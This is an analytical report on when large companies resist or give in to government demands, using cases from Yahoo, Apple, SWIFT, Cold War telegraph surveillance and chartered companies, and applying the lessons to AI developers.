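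Yahoo's defeat also made other companies easier to persuade. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that officials, with the court's permission, showed documents from the case to other technology companies to get them to turn over customer information. According to The Intercept (2014), Google, YouTube, AOL and Skype were among the other companies that supplied data to PRISM, the National Security Agency program that Yahoo had joined. This effect is part of d in the decision rule. The state gains more from defeating a prominent company than an obscure one, because other companies and their lawyers take more notice.

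Yahoo did make the government defend its program before two courts, as Rozenshtein's account would predict, though both sided with the government.

Lavabit, a much smaller company than Yahoo, resisted in a way that Yahoo could not. It was an encrypted email service with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked National Security Agency documents in 2013. After a court forced its owner to hand over the encryption keys that summer, he shut the service down. Yahoo had hundreds of millions of users and was publicly traded, and its shareholders would hardly have accepted closing its email service on principle.

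### Apple and the San Bernardino iPhone

Apple did better in a public dispute in 2016. After two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used. Apple gave the FBI older copies of the phone's data from iCloud, its online storage service, because it could read them. The phone itself was locked and might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to turn off this protection.

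Apple refused and asked the judge to withdraw the order. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, published an open letter to customers, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft supported Apple in court. The day before the hearing, the Justice Department said that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later, the FBI had the data and the government dropped the case.

In 2016, Apple refused to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple's size helped it attract publicity and allies, but it was not pivotal, because the government found another supplier within weeks and got into the phone. Apple did avoid writing the software and setting a precedent that the government could have used to demand it again. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had gone to court before asking all of its own technical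 experts for help, so some officials may have wanted the precedent as much as the data.

### Encrypted backups in Britain

Apple later let users block the method it had used to help the FBI. Its optional Advanced Data Protection setting stores the encryption keys for most iCloud data, including backups and photos, only on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even when it receives a valid warrant.

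In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, responded with a "technical capability notice". Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny* that such a notice obliges a company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, but does not itself authorize surveillance. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company has applied. The company may not reveal the notice without the government's permission. The notice is closer to state capture than the FBI's demand was, because it gives the government a continuing say over how the company designs its product.

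The demand reportedly covered users worldwide. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain but kept it everywhere else. It then challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. Withdrawing the setting gave Britain much of what it wanted at home, because Apple holds the keys to data under its standard protection. It did not give Britain access to the encrypted files of users abroad.

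Most of the pressure that changed the British position came from Washington. President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In July 2025, a British official told the Financial Times that the matter annoyed the vice president and that the Home Office would have to back down. In August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

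In September the Home Office reportedly issued a new order limited to British users. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, writes that Britain narrowed the order only after it had lost the earlier fight. Two senior British officials told the Financial Times that the US administration was no longer pressing them to rescind the order. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

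On November 19, 2026, the three judges of a UK tribunal rejected the government's argument that confirming a secret encryption notice to Apple would damage national security (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They confirmed that the government had given Apple the notice (Martin, 2026), but did not publish its contents or decide whether it was lawful. A hearing on its lawfulness should take place in the first half of 2027.

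According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple questions whether the law lets ministers regulate a company's privacy services, and whether the notice interferes with users' rights more than necessary. As of November 21, new British users still could not turn the setting on. Those who already had it on will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline.

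The British government says that such decisions belong to elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies." This is a serious argument, since nobody elected Apple to decide how much evidence the police can obtain. But it is weaker because the government refused for almost two years to admit that the notice existed, which made it hard for voters to judge the policy. The secrecy also made it harder for Apple to find allies. Two members of Congress told the tribunal in a letter that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the issue in further detail with Congress.

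Apple's size probably helped it get the White House's attention, which a small American company might not have managed. But the administration said its interest was in Americans' data, and that interest apparently faded once the demand covered only British users, even though Apple was as large as before.

### The Navalny voting app

In 2021, supporters of Alexei Navalny, Russia's jailed opposition leader, offered an app that told voters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The government had banned Navalny's organizations as extremist and demanded that Apple and Google remove the app. Both companies did so on September 17, the first day of a three-day parliamentary election.

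Officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. The Washington Post later reported that agents visited Google's top executive in Moscow at home and gave her 24 hours to have the app taken down or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel, but the agents found her there.

Wealth did little to help Apple and Google resist the Russian government's threat against their employees. Either company could have given up all its Russian sales and stayed hugely profitable, but it could not protect an employee from the Russian police. Their market share also gave the government more to gain from the threat, because they ran the main app stores for nearly all smartphones.

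A Russian law passed that summer required foreign internet companies with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia to open local offices, where the police could reach their staff. Smaller companies were exempt.

### Platform size and censorship in China

Single cases cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between companies. Research on Chinese censorship allows closer comparisons because the government sends similar demands to many platforms. Pan (2022) notes in *Controlling China's Digital Ecosystem* that controlling social media matters most when officials want to guide the public after a sudden event, which they do partly by having posts removed.

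Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2017 study that a platform's dominance makes censorship easier if the platform is domestic and harder if it is foreign. A government can block a foreign platform, but blocking also cuts off people who use it for shopping or chatting with friends, and it shows them that the government is hiding something. Removing selected posts is less conspicuous but requires the platform's cooperation. Chinese officials can order removals because domestic companies dominate social media in China and need the state's permission to operate. Governments have much less control over individual posts where American platforms dominate.

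Liu (2025), in *How Allowing a Little Bit of Dissent Helps Control Social Media*, tested the effect of size among domestic platforms. The study covers three live-streaming services, YY, 9158 and Sina Show, which block any chat message that contains a word on a secret blacklist. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group, decrypted the blacklists and downloaded them every hour from February 2015 to August 2017. Liu then recorded how quickly each platform added words about 30 unexpected events, such as the chemical warehouse explosions in Tianjin in August 2015. An earlier version, *Impact of Market Structure on Regulatory Compliance* (2021), gives these figures:

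| Platform | Estimated daily visitors | Events censored within a week |
|---|---|---|
| YY | 6.4 million | 53 percent |
| 9158 | 168,000 | 23 percent |
| Sina Show | 5,000 | 23 percent |

YY, the largest platform, censored more events than the other two and usually acted sooner, which fits the exposure hypothesis. But the other two censored equally often, although one had more than 30 times as many visitors as the other. Those two also shared a parent company, which did not own YY. Ownership might therefore explain the pattern as well as size does, and three platforms are too few to separate the two explanations.

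In Liu's model, a platform might delay censorship because censoring would lose it some users, who try the other platforms and stay only with one that doesn't censor. By delaying, it keeps those users and may gain some from its rivals, but it risks a penalty that grows with its size.

In a hypothetical example, three platforms have 60, 30 and 10 users. A platform that censors loses a fifth of its users, who divide equally between the other two. Each user is worth 1 to a platform, and a platform that delays complying is penalized 0.45 per user. The largest platform censors because the penalty for delaying would be 27, more than it could gain. The middle platform would keep 6 users by delaying and gain 6 from the largest, but its penalty would be 13.5, so it censors too. The smallest delays because its penalty is only 4.5. As a result, 90 of the 100 users face censorship.

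Now the government closes the smallest platform, which had disobeyed, and its users divide between the other two in proportion to their size, leaving them with about 67 and 33. By delaying, the middle platform would now keep about 7 users and gain the 13 who leave the largest. That total of about 20 exceeds the penalty of 15, so the middle platform also disobeys and stops censoring, and only 67 users face censorship.

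With the real data, the effect was much smaller. In Liu's simulations, closing the smallest platform cut the share of users who faced censorship by 0.89 percent, and merging the two smaller ones cut it by 0.91 percent. When the model did not let users switch platforms, censorship instead rose, by 4.41 percent after a closure and 1.20 percent after a merger. These hypothetical cases help separate two pressures on a platform. It has more to fear from the government when it is larger, but it also has a commercial reason to disobey if its users can move to a rival.

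Records from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, show a similar pattern. A former employee of its censorship department leaked internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014. CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016) describes daily logs with the orders for each shift. *The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) compares government instructions in the leaked records with what Weibo did and finds that the company disobeyed about 16 percent of them. Weibo was more likely to disobey when it feared censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent.

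Miller calls this a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose interests differ and whose work it cannot fully observe. The government wants posts removed, but Weibo needs lively discussion to attract users and advertisers. Weibo disobeyed despite being a large platform, which counts against the simplest version of the exposure hypothesis. However, it disobeyed because of competition, and a company with more market power would have faced less competition. It also disobeyed quietly, and obeyed most of the time. The records come from a single company and end in 2014, and Weibo's parent company would not confirm that they were genuine.

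A company can hardly disobey quietly if officials are watching it closely. Pan and Roberts, in *These 3 factors explain why the NBA and other companies struggle*, report that companies in China do not consistently enforce censorship in decisions that the government and the public are less likely to see, such as hiring. They also report that China blocked GitHub, an American site where programmers share code, in 2013, but soon let it back because Chinese programmers demanded it and had no good domestic substitute. GitHub's pivotal role protected it even though officials had noticed it, but it was also a much smaller political threat than a site where millions of people discuss the news.

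### What transparency reports leave out

Many technology companies publish transparency reports, which show how many government requests they receive and how often they comply. These reports provide only limited evidence on the two hypotheses. In one six-month period, Google received 16,823 requests for user data and Twitter received 2,111, according to *Developments in the Law* (2018). Each produced at least some information for about 80 percent of them, which would suggest that size makes no difference if the requests had been alike.

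A company's compliance rate can be misleading because officials decide what to ask for and whom to ask, and they learn from experience. Suppose one company fights every weak request, so officials learn to send it only strong ones. It receives 100 and complies with 95. Another company rarely objects, so officials send it 100 strong requests and 100 weak ones. It complies with all the strong requests and half of the weak ones. Its compliance rate is 75 percent, so it looks more independent than the first company, even though it gave officials 50 sets of data that they should not have had.

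The reports also count each request once, so an order for one person's emails may add the same amount to the total as an order that affects every customer. A capability notice like the one Apple received might not appear, because it is not a request for anyone's data and the company may not disclose it. A researcher could not fill this gap by asking the government either. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator ruled that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held any information about the Apple notice, as ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records.

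A company's figures may also leave out informal requests, such as the demand by phone that preceded Apple's removal of ICEBlock, and they won't show features it decided not to build because officials might object. PEPR's *Privacy Paradigms for Law Enforcement Response* says wiretaps, emergency requests and national security letters are opaque by design, while ordinary subpoenas and warrants are easier to standardize and report. The figures are therefore most complete for routine police work, where a company has the least reason to resist.

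### When size helps and when it hurts

The four main cases outside China all involved very large companies, so size alone cannot explain why some gave in and others did not. The table compares them on two other points.

| Case | Was the company foreign to the government? | Could it comply at once? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | No | Yes, it held the messages | It handed over data |
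| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | No | No, it would have had to write new software | The FBI found another way in |
| Apple and Google in Russia, 2021 | Yes | Yes, by removing an app | They removed it |
| Apple and Britain, since 2025 | Yes | Not for files under the disputed setting | Apple withdrew the setting in Britain |

Companies gave in fully when they could comply at once. When officials wanted Apple to change how its products worked, the company had time to go to court and find allies, and the government had time to find an alternative or reduce its demand. Four famous cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that technical design matters more than market share.

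Product design depends partly on how a company earns money. Apple sells devices and can promote privacy as a reason to buy them, whereas Yahoo's free email earned money from advertising. A Chinese live-streaming platform loses income when censorship interrupts its users' conversations, so it has a financial reason to delay censoring them.

Being foreign can help or hurt a company that resists government demands. The US government helped Apple against Britain but could not protect Apple's and Google's employees in Moscow. Domestic companies may profit from government control, which gives even large ones less reason to resist it. *Damocles's Switchboard* finds that after China tightened internet controls in 2014, the revenue of data-intensive Chinese companies rose 26 percent relative to that of other Chinese companies.

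The resistance hypothesis is therefore most plausible where the company can speak publicly and independent courts can rule before penalties become ruinous. Resistance is also easier if the company would have to build something new to comply, and if an ally, such as another government, shares its interest. Size then gives the company more money and public attention to support defenses that already work. The exposure hypothesis is more plausible where the company can comply immediately, the dispute is secret, or the government can arrest its employees. There, a large market share mostly increases what the government gains from a single threat.

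How well an AI developer can resist depends on what the government wants. If officials order it to hand over customers' conversations that it can read on its own servers, it is in much the same position as Yahoo. A demand to retrain a model would give it more time to resist, because its engineers would have to do the work. An American developer in a dispute with Washington also cannot count on the help that the US government gave Apple against Britain, because that same government would be making the demand.

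## Telegraph, telephone and payment networks in government service

A few companies carry messages or payments for nearly everyone, including people who have never heard of them. A government that controls one of these companies can learn or block far more than it could by pressuring an email provider such as Yahoo, where it would mostly reach the provider's own customers. US officials have used such companies since the First World War.

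### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, which gives power to the states with authority over those hubs. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines **weaponized interdependence** as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

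Hubs form for commercial reasons. Connecting 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million lines, but connecting each to a central exchange takes only 11,000. Each new member also makes the exchange more useful to the rest. Once nearly everyone has joined, a member that leaves alone loses contact with the others, so a rival exchange has to persuade many members to move together.

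A state can use a hub in two ways. It can get the hub to hand over information about the traffic passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the **panopticon effect**, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. It can also make the hub cut someone off, which they call the **chokepoint effect**.

A state's power to collect data from a network hub, or to cut other countries off from it, depends on the state's legal authority over the hub and on its domestic laws and institutions. The United States could obtain data from its internet companies, but it had few legal means to make them cut off other countries, and it saw an open internet as good for American business and for democracy. That restraint has weakened, as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

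Control of a hub firm appeals to governments because traffic is already concentrated there, so a single order can reach all of it. A target that loses access also has few alternatives. Customers who object to the firm's cooperation find it hard to leave, so the firm has less commercial reason to refuse than does a Chinese live-streaming platform whose users can switch to a rival.

### Telephones and radio, 1918–19

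On August 1, 1918, the US Post Office took control of the country's telephone and telegraph lines. Until then, according to Broadband Breakfast, AT&T, the dominant long-distance carrier, had been a regulated private monopoly. The government had already taken over the railroads, which relied heavily on the telegraph. Purple Motes' *Government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) argues that neither the railroads' needs nor any other specific wartime need clearly justified taking over every telephone system. Supporters of public ownership had campaigned for it before the war, and the Postmaster General promised to improve service to the public, a civilian aim rather than a military one.

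AT&T had apparently not refused the government anything. The takeover therefore suggests that a network's importance can be enough to lead a state to take control of it, even if its owner cooperates.

The owners could not keep their lines, but they received annual compensation. A document in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* valued AT&T's Bell System at about $1.2 billion and the other telephone companies at no more than $400 million. It predicted that the public's main objection to keeping the companies permanently would be the cost of buying them during an expensive war, and pointed out that the government could continue the annual payments instead.

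The government gave the telephone system back after a year. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) concludes that war can justify extraordinary measures only for a limited time. It also finds that governments struggle to oversee industries that need heavy investment while their technology is changing quickly. AI development also needs heavy investment, and its technology is changing quickly.

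The Navy failed to win government ownership of radio but helped choose who would own it. General Electric made the Alexanderson alternator, a transmitter that seemed likely to dominate international radio. After the war, Britain's Marconi company offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters. When General Electric asked for royalties instead, Marconi offered another $1 million toward development costs, according to the website United States Early Radio History. Stanford Hooper, a naval officer, warned Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels, who was then campaigning for government ownership, about the proposed sale.

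In April 1919, Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard met General Electric's executives in New York. According to one participant's account in the magazine Radio Broadcast, Owen Young of General Electric questioned Bullard at length and became convinced that continuing with the British deal would be unpatriotic. General Electric then bought American Marconi, the largest radio company in the United States, and used it to create the Radio Corporation of America (RCA).

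General Electric could have refused, and nobody seems to have threatened it. It gave up a large sale but gained the country's leading radio business, so the government was co-opting the company more than coercing it. American Marconi had much less choice. Its owners and managers were largely British, the government had run its stations during the war, and officials pressed it hard to sell to an American company.

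### Thirty years of telegrams

During the Second World War, military censors saw all international messages and passed copies of foreign ones to military intelligence. The Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' telegrams in peacetime, so in August 1945 it approached three companies, including RCA. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report from the Church Committee's Senate investigation in the 1970s, describes how the Army obtained the telegrams.

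Two Army representatives went to New York, where an official at the telegraph company ITT "very definitely and finally refused". Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the interception illegal. On August 21 the two men returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that the company would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president then agreed, provided the attorney general found the program legal. At that point the Army had at most two promises from other companies, both conditional.

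Lawyers for all three companies advised against taking part. The Communications Act of 1934 barred carriers from disclosing the messages they handled, and executives worried that the telegraph workers' union would expose them. The executives were willing to ignore the lawyers if the attorney general promised to protect them. The committee found no proof that he made this promise in 1945, but all three companies were taking part by early October.

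In 1947 ITT and RCA asked for assurances again. Defense Secretary James Forrestal told them they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 the administration tried to have Congress relax the law. A Senate committee approved the change, but the bill went no further, partly because officials did not want to debate it in public. Forrestal's successor renewed the assurances in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked again. They had decided at the outset to keep no documents, according to the Church Committee (1975).

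The program, known as SHAMROCK, later grew well beyond its original purpose. The companies had understood that the government would pick out only the messages of foreign targets. In the early 1960s RCA began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the National Security Agency (NSA), which had inherited the program, could search them by computer. The agency could look for names on its "watch list", which came to include Americans active in the civil rights and antiwar movements. In later years, its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies never asked the agency what it did with their customers' messages and were never told.

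SHAMROCK fits the definition of state capture in one respect. The companies stopped deciding whether to cooperate, as mid-level managers assumed the arrangement was valid and kept it going. But the government does not seem to have paid for this influence. The companies and the NSA both said that the companies received no money or favors and acted out of patriotism.

The companies could probably have stopped supplying messages. Western Union's international business had supplied far less than the others, mainly certain foreign targets' messages and all traffic to one country. Its part ended by 1972, after company officials discovered the arrangement, and it apparently suffered no penalty. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the whole program in May 1975. The NSA said that the program no longer produced valuable intelligence and that the risk of exposure had grown.

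### Qwest and the telephone companies after 2001

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect communications and call records without court orders, and the agency asked telephone companies for help. Joseph Nacchio, chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, later said he had refused a request for customers' call records in late 2001, according to a news report carried by LawFuel.

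Nacchio also described an earlier refusal. On February 27, 2001, he and James Payne, who ran Qwest's government business, met NSA officials to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract to modernize the agency's computer systems. Nacchio claimed that the officials also asked for help with another program, which Qwest's top lawyer considered illegal. *NSA solicited illegal Qwest mass wiretaps right after Bush inauguration* quotes Payne as saying Nacchio indicated that he might agree if they could find a legal way to do it. In July the agency gave Groundbreaker to other companies. The Spokesman-Review reported that Nacchio suggested in court filings that the NSA had taken business away from Qwest in retribution.

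The NSA probably asked Qwest for something that the company declined to provide, though the details remain secret. Payne supported this part of the story. An unnamed official told the New York Times that the agency had wanted only foreigners' communications and that Nacchio had misunderstood. *Did Nacchio Lie, or Just Misunderstand?* (2007), on the national security blog emptywheel, points out that this implies there was a request.

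Nobody has proved that the agency retaliated against Qwest. The lead prosecutor in Nacchio's criminal case called his version "a lie". Prosecutors also produced a document showing that Qwest was one of more than a dozen vendors to the group that won Groundbreaker, according to emptywheel's *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio* (2007), so the agency had not shut it out completely. Payne said in July 2006 that the February meeting had not concerned big contracts. In October he said that it had, and an email he wrote at the time supports the later version, according to emptywheel's *The Prosecutors’ Response to Nacchio*. But the email shows only that the contract came up, not that Qwest lost the work because of its refusal.

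In April 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of 19 counts of insider trading. He had sold stock in April and May 2001 knowing that Qwest was relying heavily on one-time deals and might miss its revenue forecast. The court sentenced him to six years in prison and fined him $19 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Qwest Chief Executive Officer Joseph Nacchio Sentenced to 72 Months* (2007).

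Nacchio wanted to tell the jury that he expected secret government contracts to improve Qwest's results, but the trial judge excluded the classified evidence. In *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio* (2008), a Tenth Circuit panel upheld the exclusion. It held that the evidence could not clear him even if true, because an insider with both secret good news and secret bad news still may not trade. The panel ordered a new trial for a different reason, but the full court reinstated the conviction 5–4 in 2009, according to ABA Journal's *En Banc Appeals Court Reinstates Conviction of Ex-Qwest CEO*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

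The courts therefore never decided whether the NSA had retaliated. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction* adds that the government contracts seem too small to explain Nacchio's optimism about the company. No public evidence shows that officials prosecuted him because of the refusal.

If Nacchio's account is right, his refusal kept the NSA from getting call records directly from Qwest. It did not stop the program, and it probably hid few of Qwest customers' calls, because a call between two companies' customers can leave a record at both. Suppose a company has 10 percent of all telephone customers, people call each other at random, and every other company cooperates. About 19 percent of calls then involve at least one of the company's customers, but only 1 percent are between two of them, so its refusal would hide about one in 19 of its customers' calls. The real share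 would be higher, since people tend to call others nearby who use the same company.

AT&T and Verizon faced several lawsuits over their alleged cooperation with the government's surveillance program, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*. Congress responded with the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on July 10, 2008. The act required courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified that the president had authorized the help and that the government had told the company it was lawful. It also required the NSA Office of the Inspector General and its counterparts at other agencies to review the program. Opponents challenged the immunity in court but failed to overturn it.

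The telegraph companies had wanted similar protection in 1947 but got only a cabinet member's assurance. Retroactive immunity makes future refusals less likely, because a company's lawyers have less reason to expect that helping the government will lead to lawsuits. Qwest, which said it had refused on legal grounds, gained nothing from the law.

### SWIFT

SWIFT, a bank-run cooperative based near Brussels, carries the messages that banks use to arrange payments. A group of European and American banks created it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the New York bank now called Citibank. By 2016 SWIFT had become a much larger hub than that system, used by about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

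In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, as a telephone operator does, and that the authorities should ask the banks. According to Farrell and Newman, SWIFT resisted such pressure for much of the 1990s.

After September 11, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made it especially hard to refuse, and it cooperated secretly for years. After the program became public, some Europeans objected that it violated civil liberties. Senior US officials, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, lobbied to save it. Farrell and Newman conclude that Europe's dominant political coalition quietly approved of the program as long as the United States shared what it learned.

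The push to disconnect Iranian banks from SWIFT began with a private campaign. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a group led by prominent former US diplomats, wrote to SWIFT accusing Iran of using the SWIFT system to pay for nuclear weapons and terrorism. On February 2 the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government impose sanctions on SWIFT. In March the European Union, under US pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear program, banned messaging services for Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT then cut them off, which its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented". Iran made their return a priority in nuclear negotiations, and the 2015 deal allowed them to reconnect.

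In 2018 the United States left that deal and threatened to sanction SWIFT unless it cut off Iranian banks again. This time the European Union objected, but SWIFT disconnected key Iranian institutions anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman had thought Washington might struggle to act alone against united European opposition, because SWIFT is based in Europe. The outcome suggests that SWIFT's location protected it less than they expected, probably because the banks that run it need access to the US financial system.

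That success may hurt the United States in the long run. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, responded by calling for European payment channels that Washington could not control. Each use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build a way around it, though they will move slowly if leaving the hub would still cut their banks off from most others.

### Requests, orders and willing firms

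The table compares how much room each firm had to refuse.

| Firm | What the state wanted | How it got or sought it | What the firm could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone companies, 1918–19 | Control of the lines | Took them over and paid the owners | Very little |
| General Electric, 1919 | American control of radio | Appealed to patriotism | The whole request |
| American Marconi, 1919 | American control of radio | Pressed it to sell | Little |
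| Telegraph companies, 1945–75 | Copies of telegrams | Asked, and promised protection | The whole request |
| Qwest, 2001 | Call records and help with a secret program | Asked | The whole request, as Nacchio says it did |
| SWIFT, after 2001 | Payment records | Issued subpoenas | Little |
| SWIFT, 2012 and 2018 | Exclusion of Iranian banks | Passed a European ban in 2012 and threatened US sanctions | Little |

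General Electric and the telegraph companies cooperated without an order, and officials mostly had only to ask. Many executives at the time had just helped to win a war. These cases fit poorly with both sides of the argument about pivotal firms. People who see companies as checks on state power assume that managers will want to refuse, while the opposing argument expects governments to have to buy or force compliance.

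Indispensability alone does not seem to explain why SWIFT, the hardest firm to replace, had the least room to refuse. SWIFT was already dominant in the 1990s, when it refused requests without any known penalty. The September 11 attacks greatly increased the value of its records to the United States without making SWIFT much harder to replace (in the earlier decision rule, G rose while s stayed high).

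AI developers resemble these hubs because a government can order them to hand over data or block foreign users. But customers don't all need to use the same model, so they can leave a developer more easily than a bank can leave SWIFT. This gives developers a commercial reason to resist such orders and weakens the government's power to cut people off. An Iranian bank cut off from SWIFT in 2012 had almost no comparable way to send payment messages, whereas a European company that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could switch to another developer's model, though perhaps a weaker one.

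## Chartered companies, railways, aircraft and oil

SWIFT and the telegraph companies served governments without changing owners. Governments went further with a trading company that ruled much of India, an oil producer, an aircraft maker and the American railroads. Three of the four had run short of money by the time the government intervened. That shortage may have mattered as much as how hard the companies were to replace.

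### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The monopoly needed periodic renewal, and the company helped secure renewals by lending the government money, including £1 million in 1744, during a war with France. It became much harder to replace after 1765, when the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The company now had an army and tax collectors there, and the British government had no administration of its own.

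For about two decades the company probably influenced Parliament more than Parliament controlled it. Dozens of members owned its stock or had grown rich working for it. In 1783 Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, tried to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company campaigned against his bill but could not have defeated it without George III, who let it be known that he would treat any peer who voted for it as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the king then dismissed the government.

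The East India Company had already given up some independence by then. In 1772 it ran out of cash and asked for help, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million on conditions. The table shows what five acts took away over the next 85 years.

| Act | What the state gained | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A governor-general and council in Bengal, first named by Parliament, and sight of the company's letters on government | Trade, most appointments and daily rule |
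| 1784 | A Board of Control, with up to six privy counsellors, that could change orders sent to India | Trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | An end to the monopoly on trade with India, except in tea | Trade with China, and rule of India under the Board |
| 1833 | An end to all the company's trading | Rule of India under the Board, and a fixed dividend |
| 1858 | Direct rule by the Crown | The dividend, until 1874 |

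The directors still had some real power in 1844, when they recalled the governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, against the cabinet's wishes. But Parliament could tighten the company's terms whenever it needed something, such as a loan in 1773 or a new charter in 1813 and 1833. The Indian rebellion of 1857 gave Parliament the occasion to take away the power the directors had left.

Partial control also made the company easier to replace. Ministers knew little about governing India in 1773. By 1858 the Board of Control had supervised the company's rule there for 74 years, and the Crown could take over its officials, soldiers and records largely unchanged. In the earlier decision rule, each stage lowered s, the loss from doing without the company. Officials who work inside an AI developer for years might likewise learn to do without its managers, though they could not take over its researchers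 as easily.

The East India Company's independence had done little for the people it ruled. The company kept collecting taxes through the Bengal famine of 1770, and such abuses were part of the argument for bringing it under state control.

### Anglo-Persian Oil

Before the First World War, the Royal Navy was switching from coal, which Britain mined at home, to oil, which it had to import. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company had found oil in Persia but needed capital to develop it. On May 20, 1914, the British government agreed to invest £2 million in ordinary shares, £1,000 in preference shares and £199,000 in debentures, a form of loan (The Spectator, 1914). This was less than half of the company's total capital of £4,799,000, but it gave the government a majority of the shares. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* puts the stake at 53 percent, while other accounts say 51. The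 government kept secret the price the navy would pay for its oil.

The navy had possible suppliers other than Anglo-Persian. Papers Past's *Oil for British Navy*, a 1914 press report, explains that the purchase would also put the government in a good position to negotiate with other oil owners. The government was buying a small supplier partly to depend less on large ones, so the case does not fit the idea that a state targets the firm it can least replace.

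Two government directors received a veto over every act of the company and its subsidiaries. To reassure the company, the government promised in a letter, later printed in Parliament's official record, Hansard (1929), to interfere in ordinary business no more than its purposes required. In the same letter it refused to enter into "any binding agreement" about the veto.

The government seems to have kept its distance in the early years. When Anglo-Persian was considering a small loan to another oil venture around the time of the purchase, the Treasury thought the government's directors need only make sure that the money was safe (Qatar Digital Library, *Turkey in Asia*). When a member of Parliament complained that ministers had made no statement on the investment since 1914, the chancellor of the exchequer referred him to the company's annual reports (Hansard, 1918). By the following year,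 Lord Inchcape was representing both the Treasury and the Admiralty on the board without pay (Hansard, 1919). A later chancellor explained that the government's directors consulted the Admiralty or the Treasury when they needed instructions (Hansard, 1922).

Most of this evidence comes from ministers, who had promised not to interfere and had reason to say they interfered little. Directors who can veto anything also seldom need to, because managers avoid proposals they expect to fail. A phone call like the one that kept US Steel's Illinois plant open would not have appeared in Hansard.

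In Persia, the company looked much less independent because its majority owner was a foreign power. When Iran nationalized the company's operations in 1951, Britain organized a boycott of Iranian oil, and in 1953 it helped overthrow Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddegh. Britain's stake had given the company a powerful defender, which is one reason a firm might welcome a government as a shareholder.

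### Hugo Junkers

Hugo Junkers was a German engineer who began building the first all-metal aircraft in 1915. The Nazi government took his company in 1933, and the usual explanation is that he would not help it rearm. Erhard Milch, who had directed the takeover as state secretary for aviation, told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that Junkers had refused a government request and that the state had therefore taken the plant and paid him in cash.

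Byers (2002), in *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany*, draws on the Junkers company's archives to give a more complicated account. Hugo Junkers had done secret military work for the German army in the 1920s, and in February 1933 he told Hermann Göring he was ready to serve the state's needs, but he would not give up control of his patents and research. Officials wanted the patents so that other factories could mass-produce his designs, and some of them had resented him since the First World War.

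The state first gained leverage over Junkers through debt, under the democratic Weimar Republic. In 1931 his engine company could not pay a supplier. The transport ministry arranged a year's delay, but Junkers had to pledge 7.5 million marks' worth of shares in his aircraft company. By March 1932 the whole group was insolvent. The ministry suspended its payments to the aircraft company, and in May a creditors' committee followed the ministry's recommendation and put aircraft production under new managers. To get the pledged shares back, Junkers sold his oldest and most profitable business to Bosch for 3 million marks. He still owned 178 patents and most of the shares in the aircraft and engine companies.

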